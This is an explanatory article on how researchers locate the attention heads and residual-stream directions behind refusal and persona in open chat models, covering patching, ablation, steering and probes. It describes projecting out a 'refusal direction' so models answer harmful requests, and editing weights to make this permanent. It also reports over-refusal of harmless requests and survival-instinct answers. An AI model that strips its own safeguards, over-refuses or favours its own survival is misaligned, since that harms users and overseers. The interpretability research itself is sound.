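# Attention heads behind refusal and style in chat language models

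## Chat models, attention heads, refusal and style

A chat language model is a neural network trained to converse with people. It writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It answers most requests and refuses some, and both its answers and its refusals have a recognisable style, which may be courteous, quick to agree, or in the voice of a character that an operator has requested. Nearly all current chat models are transformers, networks in which units called attention heads carry information from one token to another. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its inner workings, have looked for the heads and layers that make a model refuse and those that give it its style.

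Developers train a chat model in two stages. Pretraining on text from the web teaches the network to predict the next token, and post-training then makes its replies helpful and harmless. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes post-training as usually some mixture of supervised fine-tuning (further training on example instructions with good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback, and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. These methods adjust the network's existing weights rather than adding a separate refusal module, and *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) describes this adjustment as the way safety behaviour enters the model. Engineers therefore don't know in advance which part of the network a refusal comes from.

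### From a request to the first word of the reply

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example request "how to kill the lights in my room?", which is harmless but contains "kill", a word common in harmful requests.

According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide, a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Software therefore puts the user's request into a chat template, which uses marker tokens to separate the speakers. In the format described in Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation, the prompt begins with a marker and a system message containing standing instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant". Next come a header naming the user, the request, an end-of-turn marker and a header naming the assistant. The model then writes its reply. Other model families use different markers; Llama 2 closes the request with an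 instruction tag. Hugging Face warns that if a model expects an assistant header and the prompt lacks one, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call the template tokens after the request the post-instruction tokens.

A tokeniser turns the framed text into a list of token numbers, and the model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. Each position in the sequence has its own running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding and which every layer adds to.

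A transformer layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from the current position and earlier ones. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately, then works on the result. Let $x_i^{(l)}$ stand for the residual stream at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues the layer computes

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

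Attention at position $i$ covers only positions 1 to $i$, so a token cannot use information from later tokens. The formula leaves out the encoding of word order and layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each component processes it.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at each position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software chooses the next token using only the probabilities at the last position. For the request about the lights, the most likely first token might be "You" or "To", but in an overcautious model it might be "Sorry". The software adds the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an end-of-turn marker.

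### The tokens between request and reply

The first word of the reply depends on the vector at the last post-instruction token, so any information that affects whether the model answers or refuses must reach that position by the last layer. Vectors at earlier positions can draw on less of the request. In a request to "kill the lights", the vector at "kill" cannot reflect whether the request is harmful, because it is computed without "the lights".

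The post-instruction tokens are also useful to researchers because they and their embeddings are the same for every request. If the vectors at these positions differ between a request about lights and a request about explosives, attention heads have carried the difference there, because an MLP has no access to other positions. MLPs may then transform that information.

The last token of the request also comes late enough. Zhao and colleagues compare it with the last post-instruction token and point out that both take in the entire request, so they differ only by the markers between them. Citing earlier work, they add that a position's vector can hold plans for later tokens in the reply. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose a stronger hypothesis, that aligned models rely too much on information gathered in the template region when they make safety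 decisions, which leaves them open to attack. The architecture doesn't require a model to work this way. A model could determine the refusal at the last word of the request and carry that result forward, or it could begin to answer and then stop.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes a format for models that reason before they answer. A marker that opens the model's reasoning comes straight after the template, and another marker separates the reasoning from the answer. The first word of the answer therefore comes after reasoning that the model wrote, which differs from one request to the next, instead of directly after the template.

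### A layer as a sum over heads

Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. The usual description stacks their results into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that the same calculation is a sum. Cut the output matrix into one block $W_O^h$ per head, write $r_i^h$ for the result of head $h$ at position $i$, and the layer's attention output becomes

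$$\mathrm{Attn}(x_{1:i}) = \sum_{h} W_O^{h}\, r_i^{h}$$

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, begin their search for the heads behind persona from this decomposition. And because layers only ever add to the residual stream, the vector that reaches the unembedding is itself one long sum:

$$x_i^{\text{final}} = \text{embedding}_i + \sum_{l}\Big(\sum_{h} a_i^{l,h} + m_i^{l}\Big)$$

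Here $a_i^{l,h}$ is the vector that head $h$ of layer $l$ wrote at position $i$, and $m_i^{l}$ is the vector from that layer's MLP.

Suppose that refusal becomes more likely as the stream's component along some direction $u$ grows. The dot product $u \cdot x_i^{\text{final}}$ splits into one number per term. Each head contributes $u \cdot a_i^{l,h}$, which is positive if the head pushed towards refusal and negative if it pushed away. The standard experimental tools change the sum and let the rest of the model run. Ablation removes a vector, such as one head's term, patching replaces it with the corresponding vector from another run, and steering adds a vector.

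The figure for a head covers only its direct contribution. Later heads and MLPs read a stream that includes this head's output, so removing one term can change many others. A later component can also cancel what an earlier one wrote by writing its negative, leaving little of a large early contribution by the end. Layer normalisation adds a smaller complication because it rescales the whole vector by an amount that depends on all the terms together. MLPs are harder to decompose than attention. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis of toy models with at most two layers, and called the omission a major weakness.

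An attention head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues, while the residual stream has hundreds in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Two heads can therefore write to separate parts of the stream without interfering with each other.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head computes its output in steps. It multiplies the residual stream at each position $j$ by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value vector, mixes the value vectors in proportions $A_{ij}$, and multiplies the mixture by $W_O$. For one head, put together:

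$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\big(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\big)$$

The proportions $A_{ij}$ are shares of attention that add up to 1 for each position $i$. The matrix $W_Q$ turns the current token into a query, $W_K$ turns each candidate token into a key, and the proportions depend on how well the query matches each key. Together, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the QK circuit, which determines which tokens the head attends to. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit (for output and value), which determines what the head passes on from those tokens.

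Elhage and colleagues describe a hypothetical head whose QK circuit makes it attend back to an earlier "keep" whenever the current token is "in" or "at". When the head attends to "keep", its OV circuit raises the probability that the next token is "mind" or "bay". The head therefore helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it copies from "keep" does not depend on the current token.

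A head that contributes to refusals has the same two halves. Its QK circuit might direct attention from the assistant header to the end of the request, and its OV circuit might use the information there to make "Sorry" more likely. An attention map shows which positions a head attends to but not what it writes, so two heads with identical maps may push the reply in opposite directions. After the first layer, a head also reads more than the individual word at each position. Earlier heads may have moved information about "kill" to the position of "lights", so a later head that attends to "lights" can respond to the whole phrase.

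Izawa and colleagues examine two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Their heads are slightly less separate than the formula implies, because both families use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Each head still has its own queries and its own block of the output matrix, so the sum over heads holds.

### What counts as refusal

The central case is a model declining a harmful request. These refusals tend to be formulaic, and Arditi and colleagues mention "I'm sorry" and "As an AI" as characteristic phrases.

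Models also refuse harmless prompts by mistake. Zhao and colleagues call this over-refusal when it happens because a model's refusal mechanisms are too strong. A model that would not explain how to kill the lights, for example, would be over-refusing. Other refusals have nothing to do with harm. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) separates requests that a model should not fulfil from those that it cannot, such as a question about events later than its training text. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reviews proposals that extend the category further, to incomplete or unsupported requests and to requests that treat the model as a human being. It also describes safe completion, an alternative to complying fully or refusing, which meets the user's underlying need but leaves out the harmful details.

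Interpretability experiments tend to use a much coarser division. Arditi and colleagues, for example, contrast a set of harmful instructions with a set of harmless ones. Differences inside the model between the two sets could come from recognising harm or from deciding to decline, and researchers cannot tell which from this contrast alone. Results about harmful requests also may not apply to refusals for lack of knowledge, which may depend on quite different components.

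### What counts as style

Style is the manner of a reply, including its persona, tone, politeness and readiness to agree with the user. In an example from the Hugging Face guide, the system message specifies a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The sample reply, in pirate talk, is that humans cannot eat helicopters. A different system message would change the wording but could leave the answer the same.

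The separation is not always so easy. Izawa and colleagues study six personas. They class humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless) as personality traits, and evil, sycophancy (excessive agreeableness) and hallucination (making up information) as safety-related traits. A sycophantic model that endorses a user's false claim changes the content of its answer along with the tone, and so does a model that invents facts. A researcher can try to call up each of the six personas with a system message, then compare the model's activations with those under a neutral one.

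A refusal also has a style, since a model can decline a request curtly or with an apology and an offer of other help. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* treats a refusal as a face-threatening act, a term from the study of politeness for an act that threatens a person's self-image or freedom of action.

### Concentrated or spread out

Refusal and style may each depend on a few identifiable parts of the network or on all of it. For safety, *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* frames this question in terms of "safety regions", subsets of a model's parameters where safety behaviour would be systematically located.

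If refusal depended on a handful of heads, a developer could monitor them for signs of an attack, or hold them fixed while fine-tuning the model for another task, but anyone with the weights could also switch them off. If it depended on hundreds of components, removing a few would do little damage, but an auditor could not check the mechanism by inspecting only a few. If some heads set only the tone, a developer could change the model's persona without making its answers worse. But if the same heads served both persona and refusal, changing the persona could also change which requests the model accepts. Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that robust refusal becomes essential once models can take actions in the real world.

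Refusal could also be concentrated in one respect and spread out in another, so evidence for one kind of concentration does not establish another. For example, fifty heads could each write a small amount along the same direction of the residual stream, which would concentrate refusal in one direction but spread it over many heads. Refusal could also depend on a few token positions but involve every layer.

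Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, because the experiments require access to activations inside the network. Outside researchers mostly can't run these experiments on the proprietary models that many people use, and findings from open-weight models may not hold for them.

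## How researchers measure what a head does

To test what an attention head does, researchers change something inside the model, then measure whether the model refuses more or less than before. The result can depend on what they change and how they measure refusal, so researchers studying the same model can identify different heads.

### Measuring refusal

The cheapest measure uses only the first token of the reply. The scores that enter the softmax are called logits. The logit difference compares a token that begins refusals with one that begins compliant answers:

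$$m = \operatorname{logit}(\text{Sorry}) - \operatorname{logit}(\text{Sure}) = (w_{\text{Sorry}} - w_{\text{Sure}}) \cdot x^{\text{final}}$$

Here $w_t$ is the unembedding vector for token $t$. If we ignore layer normalisation, each head adds its own amount to $m$. Partly for this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit differences to probabilities. They note that raising a logit by 2 can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

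Models don't all refuse with the same word. Arditi and colleagues therefore chose a small set $\mathcal{R}$ of tokens that usually begin refusals in each model family, added up their probabilities and took the log-odds:

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t, \qquad \text{refusal metric} = \log \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

For Qwen the set contains the first tokens of "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and for Llama 3 it contains only "I". A value above zero means these tokens have more than half the total probability. The calculation takes one pass through the model, whereas generating a full reply can take hundreds.

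But "I" also begins "I'd be glad to help", and a reply can change course after its first word. Another problem, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe, is that the logit difference can rise when either of its terms changes. On a harmless request, an unaltered model gives "Sure" a high logit. An intervention that only damages the model will flatten its logits and lower the one for "Sure", so $m$ rises even if "Sorry" has become no more likely. Checking the two logits separately shows when this has happened.

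Arditi and colleagues use phrase matching, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of twelve phrases, such as "I apologize" or "I'm unable to", anywhere in the text. They also publish replies that this method misclassifies. Asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an altered Llama 3 70B offered to help and then explained that the Earth is round. This counted as compliance because the reply contained no refusal phrase. An altered Qwen 72B declined a request to break into a laboratory but then supplied an outline anyway, and its reply counted as a refusal.

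A judge model can catch both cases because it assesses the content. Arditi and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a model fine-tuned to detect harmful text. It receives the conversation and a list of eleven categories of unsafe content, then labels the last reply safe or unsafe. A model whose reply is labelled safe may not have refused. When an altered Gemma 7B answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a mixture of baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, the judge correctly labelled the reply safe, although the model had tried to comply. Incoherent text can also be labelled safe.

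Researchers also use judges to measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. The ASR depends on the test conditions as well as the intervention. Arditi and colleagues measured an ASR of 22.6% for an altered Llama 2 7B with its default system message and 79.9% without a system message. For Qwen 7B, the difference was small (79.2% with and 74.8% without). ASRs therefore can't be compared across studies unless the studies used similar prompts and judges.

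### Activation patching in both directions

Patching requires two prompts that lead to different behaviour. For example, a model might answer "how to kill the lights in my room?" but refuse "how to kill the guests in my room?". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations.

To test whether a head's output is sufficient for refusal, the researcher reruns the harmless request but replaces that output with the one stored from the harmful run. If the model now refuses, the stored output was sufficient when everything else came from the harmless run. To test necessity, the researcher puts the head's output from the harmless run into the harmful run. If the model no longer refuses, the original output was necessary when everything else came from the harmful run. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first test denoising and the second noising, where the "clean" run is the one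 that shows the behaviour being studied.

The two tests can give different results for the same head. Suppose two heads detect harm and a signal from either one makes the model refuse. Patching either head's output from the harmful run into the harmless run causes a refusal. Patching one head's output from the harmless run into the harmful run doesn't stop the refusal, because the other head still sends its signal. A researcher who ran only this second test might conclude that neither head mattered. If the model instead needs both signals to refuse, the results reverse, because each head is necessary but neither is sufficient alone. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these arrangements as OR gates and AND gates. Self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing one, also makes heads look less necessary.

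Sufficiency is easy to overinterpret for late components, because a vector recorded near the end of the harmful run already depends on all earlier layers. Replacing the whole residual stream after the last layer, at the position that predicts the first word, would reproduce the first-word prediction every time without showing where the model computed it. Researchers therefore usually start with the residual stream, layer by layer and position by position, and then test individual heads. Path patching changes only what one component receives from another, so it can distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that works through a later head.

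The choice of prompts determines what patching can find. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre finds the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds those that handle the language. The lights and guests prompts differ in both harmfulness and topic. A head that only passes on the word "guests" could therefore cause a refusal when patched, because the model would then be processing a different request. Reading the full reply helps show which difference caused the refusal. If the refusal still mentions lights, the patch probably changed how the model handles harm without changing the topic.

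Copying activations between two prompts is harder when the prompts differ in length. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score replies during training, copies activations only at the positions that both inputs share, counting from the start. For refusal, researchers can instead match the post-instruction tokens.

### Three ways to remove a head

Ablation needs no second prompt. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of prompts. Uniform-attention ablation leaves the head in place but makes it attend equally to every position it can see. For a head at position $i$, in the notation used above for attention:

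$$a_i^{\text{zero}} = 0, \qquad a_i^{\text{mean}} = \bar{a}, \qquad a_i^{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{i} \sum_{j \le i} W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning inside the network, though it is a natural choice for "no contribution". A head may write much the same vector on every request, and later layers may have adapted to that vector during training. Zero ablation removes this constant vector along with the information about the request, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to refusal. *reward-lens* classes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction, meaning that it creates activations unlike those the model normally computes.

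Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a head's output and removes the variation between prompts. Its effect depends on which prompts are used to compute the average. An average over harmful requests would leave most of the head's usual refusal signal in place, while an average over harmless ones would remove it, much as patching does.

Uniform attention stops the QK circuit from selecting tokens but leaves the OV circuit working. If a head gives 80% of its attention to one harmful word in a twenty-token prompt, uniform attention cuts that share to 5%, and the head's output becomes an equal mix of information from all twenty tokens. A head that already attends evenly would barely change, however important its output was. A null result therefore shows that the head doesn't depend on selecting particular tokens, but not whether the model needs the head.

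*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, also lists random ablation and resample ablation, which replace the head's output with values from elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching from a second prompt over ablation. Two well-matched prompts share their language, format and much of their content, so the experiment isolates one difference and disturbs the model less. Zero ablation could flag a head that helps the model read English, because a model that cannot read the request may not refuse it.

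### Directions in the residual stream

Researchers can also intervene on a direction, to which many heads may contribute. The usual way to find one is difference-in-means. Let $H$ be a set of harmful requests, $S$ a set of harmless ones, and $x(p)$ the residual stream for request $p$ at a fixed layer and token position. Then

$$d = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{p \in H} x(p) - \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{q \in S} x(q)$$

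Arditi and colleagues computed this vector at every layer and post-instruction token, using 128 requests of each kind, then compared the candidates on separate validation prompts. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction there might correspond only to the word "I". Removing it would stop the model from writing that word without affecting any more general representation of refusal.

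Steering adds the vector to the residual stream, with a coefficient $\alpha$ that sets the strength:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

A negative $\alpha$ subtracts it. Projecting the direction out uses the unit vector $\hat{d} = d / \lVert d \rVert$ and removes whatever component the activation has along it:

$$x' = x - (\hat{d} \cdot x)\, \hat{d}$$

Steering adds the same vector to every activation, while projection removes a different amount of it from each. Arditi and colleagues added their vector at one layer and all token positions, but projected it out at every layer and position so that later components could not add it back.

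Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, showed that a steering vector doesn't require a large dataset. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added the result to the model's activations as it continued other text. They tuned the coefficient and the layer, and report that coefficients usually stay below 15 in magnitude. A coefficient well above 1 shifts the activations much further than the difference between the two original prompts. Success at that strength shows that the vector can control the text, but the model may never produce a signal that strong on its own.

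How researchers group their prompts affects what a direction means. A direction found by comparing harmful and harmless requests may also reflect differences in subject, vocabulary and grammar. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares requests the model refused with requests it didn't refuse. This ties the direction more closely to behaviour, although the refused requests will still tend to be more harmful. As a check, the study added the direction on questions the model had answered and removed it on questions the model had refused. A direction that changes behaviour both ways has a causal effect, but its meaning may still be unclear. Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and accept that it might represent harm or danger.

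### Scoring heads along a direction

Once researchers have a direction, they can measure how strongly each head writes along it. The score of head $h$ is $\hat{d} \cdot a^h$, the projection of its output $a^h$ onto the unit direction $\hat{d}$. Arditi and colleagues call this direct feature attribution. They used it to select the heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction on harmful requests.

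In a hypothetical model, the residual stream has only two dimensions, and its average activation is $(5,1)$ on harmful requests and $(1,1)$ on harmless ones. The table gives each component's average output.

| Component | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Head B | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Head C | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
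| Everything else | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Total | (1, 1) | (5, 1) | (4, 0) |

The difference-in-means vector is $(4,0)$, and its unit vector is $(1,0)$. Head A supplies three quarters of the gap, and head B supplies the other quarter. If a researcher scores heads only by their output on harmful requests, head C scores 2 and ranks above B, even though C writes the same vector on every request. Scoring each head by the difference in its output between the two conditions correctly gives C a score of zero.

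Suppose the model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 2.5. Zero ablation of A lowers the harmful total from $(5,1)$ to $(2,1)$, so the model stops refusing. Patching in A's harmless output has the same effect. Mean ablation over an equal mixture of both kinds of request replaces A's output with $(1.5,0)$, which gives a total of $(3.5,1)$, and the model still refuses. Removing B alone leaves $(4,1)$ and a refusal, so a measure that records only whether the model refuses would miss B's contribution. Zero ablation of C gives $(3,1)$, which makes C look twice as important as B, but mean ablation of C changes nothing.

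Adding the direction $(4,0)$ to the harmless average $(1,1)$ gives the harmful average $(5,1)$, and subtracting it from the harmful average gives the harmless one. Projecting the direction out moves both averages to $(0,1)$, which is lower along the direction than the original harmless average. In a real model, the part removed from harmless requests might have some other use.

In the table, we assume that the heads work independently. If B wrote its vector only in response to A's output, removing A would also remove B's contribution and lower the total to $(1,1)$. The direct scores would still be 3 and 1, so only an intervention would reveal that B depends on A.

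### Probes on head outputs

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. If a probe can predict from one head's output whether a request is harmful, the output carries information about harm, but the model may not use that information.

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, used probes to choose which heads to steer for truthfulness rather than refusal. According to *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), ITI trains a logistic regression on each head's activations, ranks the heads by how well the probes predict truthful answers, and selects the best ones. During generation, it shifts each selected head's activations by a multiple of the mean difference between truthful and untruthful answers. Logistic regression can separate the two kinds of answer only with a flat boundary, so it may miss heads that encode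 the distinction nonlinearly.

REAL replaces the linear probe with a vector-quantised autoencoder, a network that compresses each head's activation into a short sequence of codes from a learned codebook and reconstructs the activation from them. An extra training term pulls together the representations of answers with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. REAL then trains two small sequence models, one on the codes from truthful answers and one on the codes from untruthful answers. For a new answer, it takes the log-probability of the codes under the first model and subtracts their log-probability under the second. A head's score is the probability that this difference is higher for a random truthful answer than for a random untruthful one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. REAL steers heads with higher scores more strongly.

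Zhan and colleagues tested the selections on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw answers based on common misconceptions. On Llama 2 7B Chat, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 28.5% without steering to 32.8% with ITI and 37.0% with REAL. On Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, ITI reduced accuracy from 40.2% to 24.5%, while REAL raised it to 44.4%. The headline improvement of 81.5% over ITI comes from Qwen, where REAL's relative gain over the unsteered model is about 10%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that grouped-query attention may explain ITI's failure on Qwen.

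The two methods' lists of the 48 highest-ranked heads in the Qwen model had very little overlap, so a published list of heads depends heavily on the scoring method. REAL's better results show that its heads are good places to add a vector, but showing that the unsteered model relies on those heads to answer truthfully would require patching or ablation. The same caution applies to refusal heads found with probes.

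### Approximating many patches with gradients

Patching requires at least one run of the model for each connection. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, count 8,790 connections in the part of Gemma 2 2B that they study and 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B. Attribution patching instead estimates all of their effects from gradients, which measure how much the outcome would change after a very small change in each activation. It multiplies each gradient by the actual difference in that activation between the two runs.

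A gradient can mislead when the outcome responds unevenly. If refusal rises steeply at first and then levels off, the gradient at the top is close to zero even though the whole change had a large effect. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging gradients at several points between the runs. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, its estimate is

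$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u,v) = (u - u^*)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \frac{\partial\, m\big(x^* + \tfrac{k}{T}(x - x^*)\big)}{\partial v}$$

The earlier component outputs $u$ and $u^*$ in the two runs, the inputs are $x$ and $x^*$, and $m$ is the outcome measure, such as a logit difference. IE is the indirect effect, the change in the outcome that passes through this connection. Cheng and colleagues use ten steps.

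They adapt the method to steering by comparing a steered and an unsteered run on the same text, instead of two different prompts. Between the runs, they increase the steering vector from zero to full strength. At each position in the reply where the two runs favour different next tokens, they compute the logit difference between those tokens, then average the estimated effects over positions and replies. Measuring beyond the first token includes refusals that develop later in the reply, but the method still scores predictions along a fixed text rather than replies that the model writes freely.

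EAP-IG produces a ranking of connections, and the ranking needs a test with real interventions. Cheng and colleagues build a circuit $C$ from high-scoring connections, set all the others to their unsteered values, and calculate its faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the full steered model and $\varnothing$ is the unsteered one. A value of 0.85, the paper's threshold for a faithful circuit, means the circuit recovers 85% of steering's effect on the logit difference. The share of replies that are the same can differ from 85%, and a faithful circuit may not be the smallest possible one.

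### Controls

If a researcher ablates ten selected heads and refusal falls, the model might be sensitive to losing any ten heads. Researchers can test this by ablating ten random heads, preferably from the same layers and with outputs of similar size. Cheng and colleagues made this kind of comparison for circuits and found that random circuits twice the size of their smallest faithful ones had a faithfulness below 10%, so which connections were included mattered much more than how many.

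Testing low-ranked components as well as high-ranked ones can show that an effect is less specific to the top components than the ranking suggests. Zhan and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat against answers that express a survival instinct, using either the five layers that REAL ranked highest or the five it ranked lowest. The average probability of such answers fell from 0.534 to 0.322 with the top layers and to 0.355 with the bottom ones. The ranking worked better for increasing the behaviour, since steering the top layers raised the probability to 0.618 while steering the bottom layers lowered it to 0.490.

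Researchers should also choose heads on one set of prompts and test them on another. With hundreds of heads to choose from, some will score well on a small sample by chance. Even the final test is noisy when it uses few prompts. With 100 requests and a refusal rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points.

A change in refusal means little if the model can no longer write sensible text. Turner and colleagues therefore reported fluency and relevance as well as toxicity. Their steering reduced the toxicity score of OPT, an open model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8 and its relevance fell. Researchers can also check for damage with general benchmarks, though it can appear on one benchmark and not another. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from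 65.8% to 65.0%, while its TruthfulQA score fell from 51.7% to 48.3%. They use several measures of coherence because they consider every available one flawed.

Harmless requests need a check of their own. Arditi and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts before and after removing a candidate direction, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

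The divergence is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical. The researchers rejected directions with a divergence of 0.1 or more. The check covers only the first token of the reply, so it could miss later changes.

When an intervention is meant to increase refusal, researchers also need to count refusals of harmless requests, known as over-refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal and found that steering with them produced a shared trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The choice of harmless prompts also matters. Arditi and colleagues drew theirs from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with requests such as describing two benefits of going to college. A model could pass a test made of such requests and still refuse harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as explaining how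 to kill the lights.

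## The refusal direction and how it produces a refusal

Researchers found the refusal direction after first looking for a circuit. They used activation patching and related methods to identify the heads and neurons that contributed most to refusals. This gave them a rough circuit but taught them little about how a model refuses. They then searched the residual stream, which all these components write to, for one signal that appears whenever a model is about to refuse.

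### One vector in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues tested thirteen open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3). The developers of Gemma and Llama used preference optimisation for safety training, while those of Qwen and Yi used fine-tuning.

For each model, the researchers computed a candidate difference-in-means vector at every layer and post-instruction token, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens had 160 candidates. To choose one, they used 32 more requests of each kind. They projected each candidate out and measured the log-odds of refusal on the harmful requests, then added it and measured the log-odds on the harmless ones. They kept the candidates that raised the average log-odds on harmless requests above zero and passed the checks on side effects and late layers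 described above. They then chose the one whose removal lowered refusal most.

The chosen vectors came from between a quarter and just over three quarters of the way through the network and, in nine of the thirteen models, from the last post-instruction token. Removing the vector brought the average log-odds of refusal on harmful validation requests below −4 in every model, which corresponds to a probability of less than 2% that the reply starts with a typical refusal token. Adding the vector was less reliable. It raised the average log-odds on harmless requests to 7.7 in Llama 3 8B but only to 0.1 in Llama 3 70B, which is close to even odds.

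In the main tests, which used new requests, the unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark that covers ten kinds of misuse, including fraud, malware and physical harm. With the direction projected out, the models refused much less often and wrote replies that Llama Guard 2 labelled unsafe. Adding the vector made the models refuse more often on 100 harmless requests from Alpaca. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three benefits of yoga for physical health because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Anyone with a model's weights can make the removal permanent by editing them so that no component can write along the direction.

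Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The evidence for sufficiency is straightforward, since adding this one vector makes the model decline ordinary requests. Necessity is less clear, because a model can decline for more than one reason. Llama 2 models with the direction removed answered far fewer harmful requests with their default system message than without it, possibly because the message tells them to avoid harmful content. The researchers suggest that these models had lost their trained refusals but could still follow instructions, including one to avoid harm.

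They also describe the work as an existence proof and say their method of extracting the direction is probably not the best one. This leaves open whether a model has other directions that work equally well. They also could not tell from their data what the direction represents, because harmfulness and refusal were almost perfectly correlated in their validation and test sets. They had removed harmful requests that a model was unlikely to refuse and harmless requests that it was likely to refuse.

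### Many directions with the same effect

A difference-in-means vector captures whatever separates two sets of activations on average. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for refusal directions by gradient descent. They started from a random vector and, keeping the model's weights fixed, adjusted the vector to reduce a loss with three terms. The first term falls when projecting the vector out makes the model answer harmful requests. The second falls when adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless requests. The third grows when projecting the vector out changes the model's replies to harmless requests.

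Across models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the trained directions were about as good as difference-in-means directions at removing refusal by projection, and on average better at removing it by subtraction. Projecting out the trained direction also lowered TruthfulQA scores less. Qwen2.5 14B fell from 70.8 to 67.9, compared with 63.3 for the difference-in-means direction, and averaged over seven models the loss was 40% smaller with the trained direction. Part of the difference-in-means vector therefore seems to have little to do with refusal.

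The researchers then looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They trained $n$ perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$ together, so that any mixture of them with non-negative weights would work:

$$\mathcal{R}_n = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

This set is a cone. The weights cannot be negative because a negative weight would subtract a refusal direction and cancel part of the effect. The researchers tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random and projecting each one out separately. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions in the cone became much less effective, and this happened at fewer dimensions in small models than in large ones. They suggest that the wider residual stream of a large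 model has room for more distinct refusal directions.

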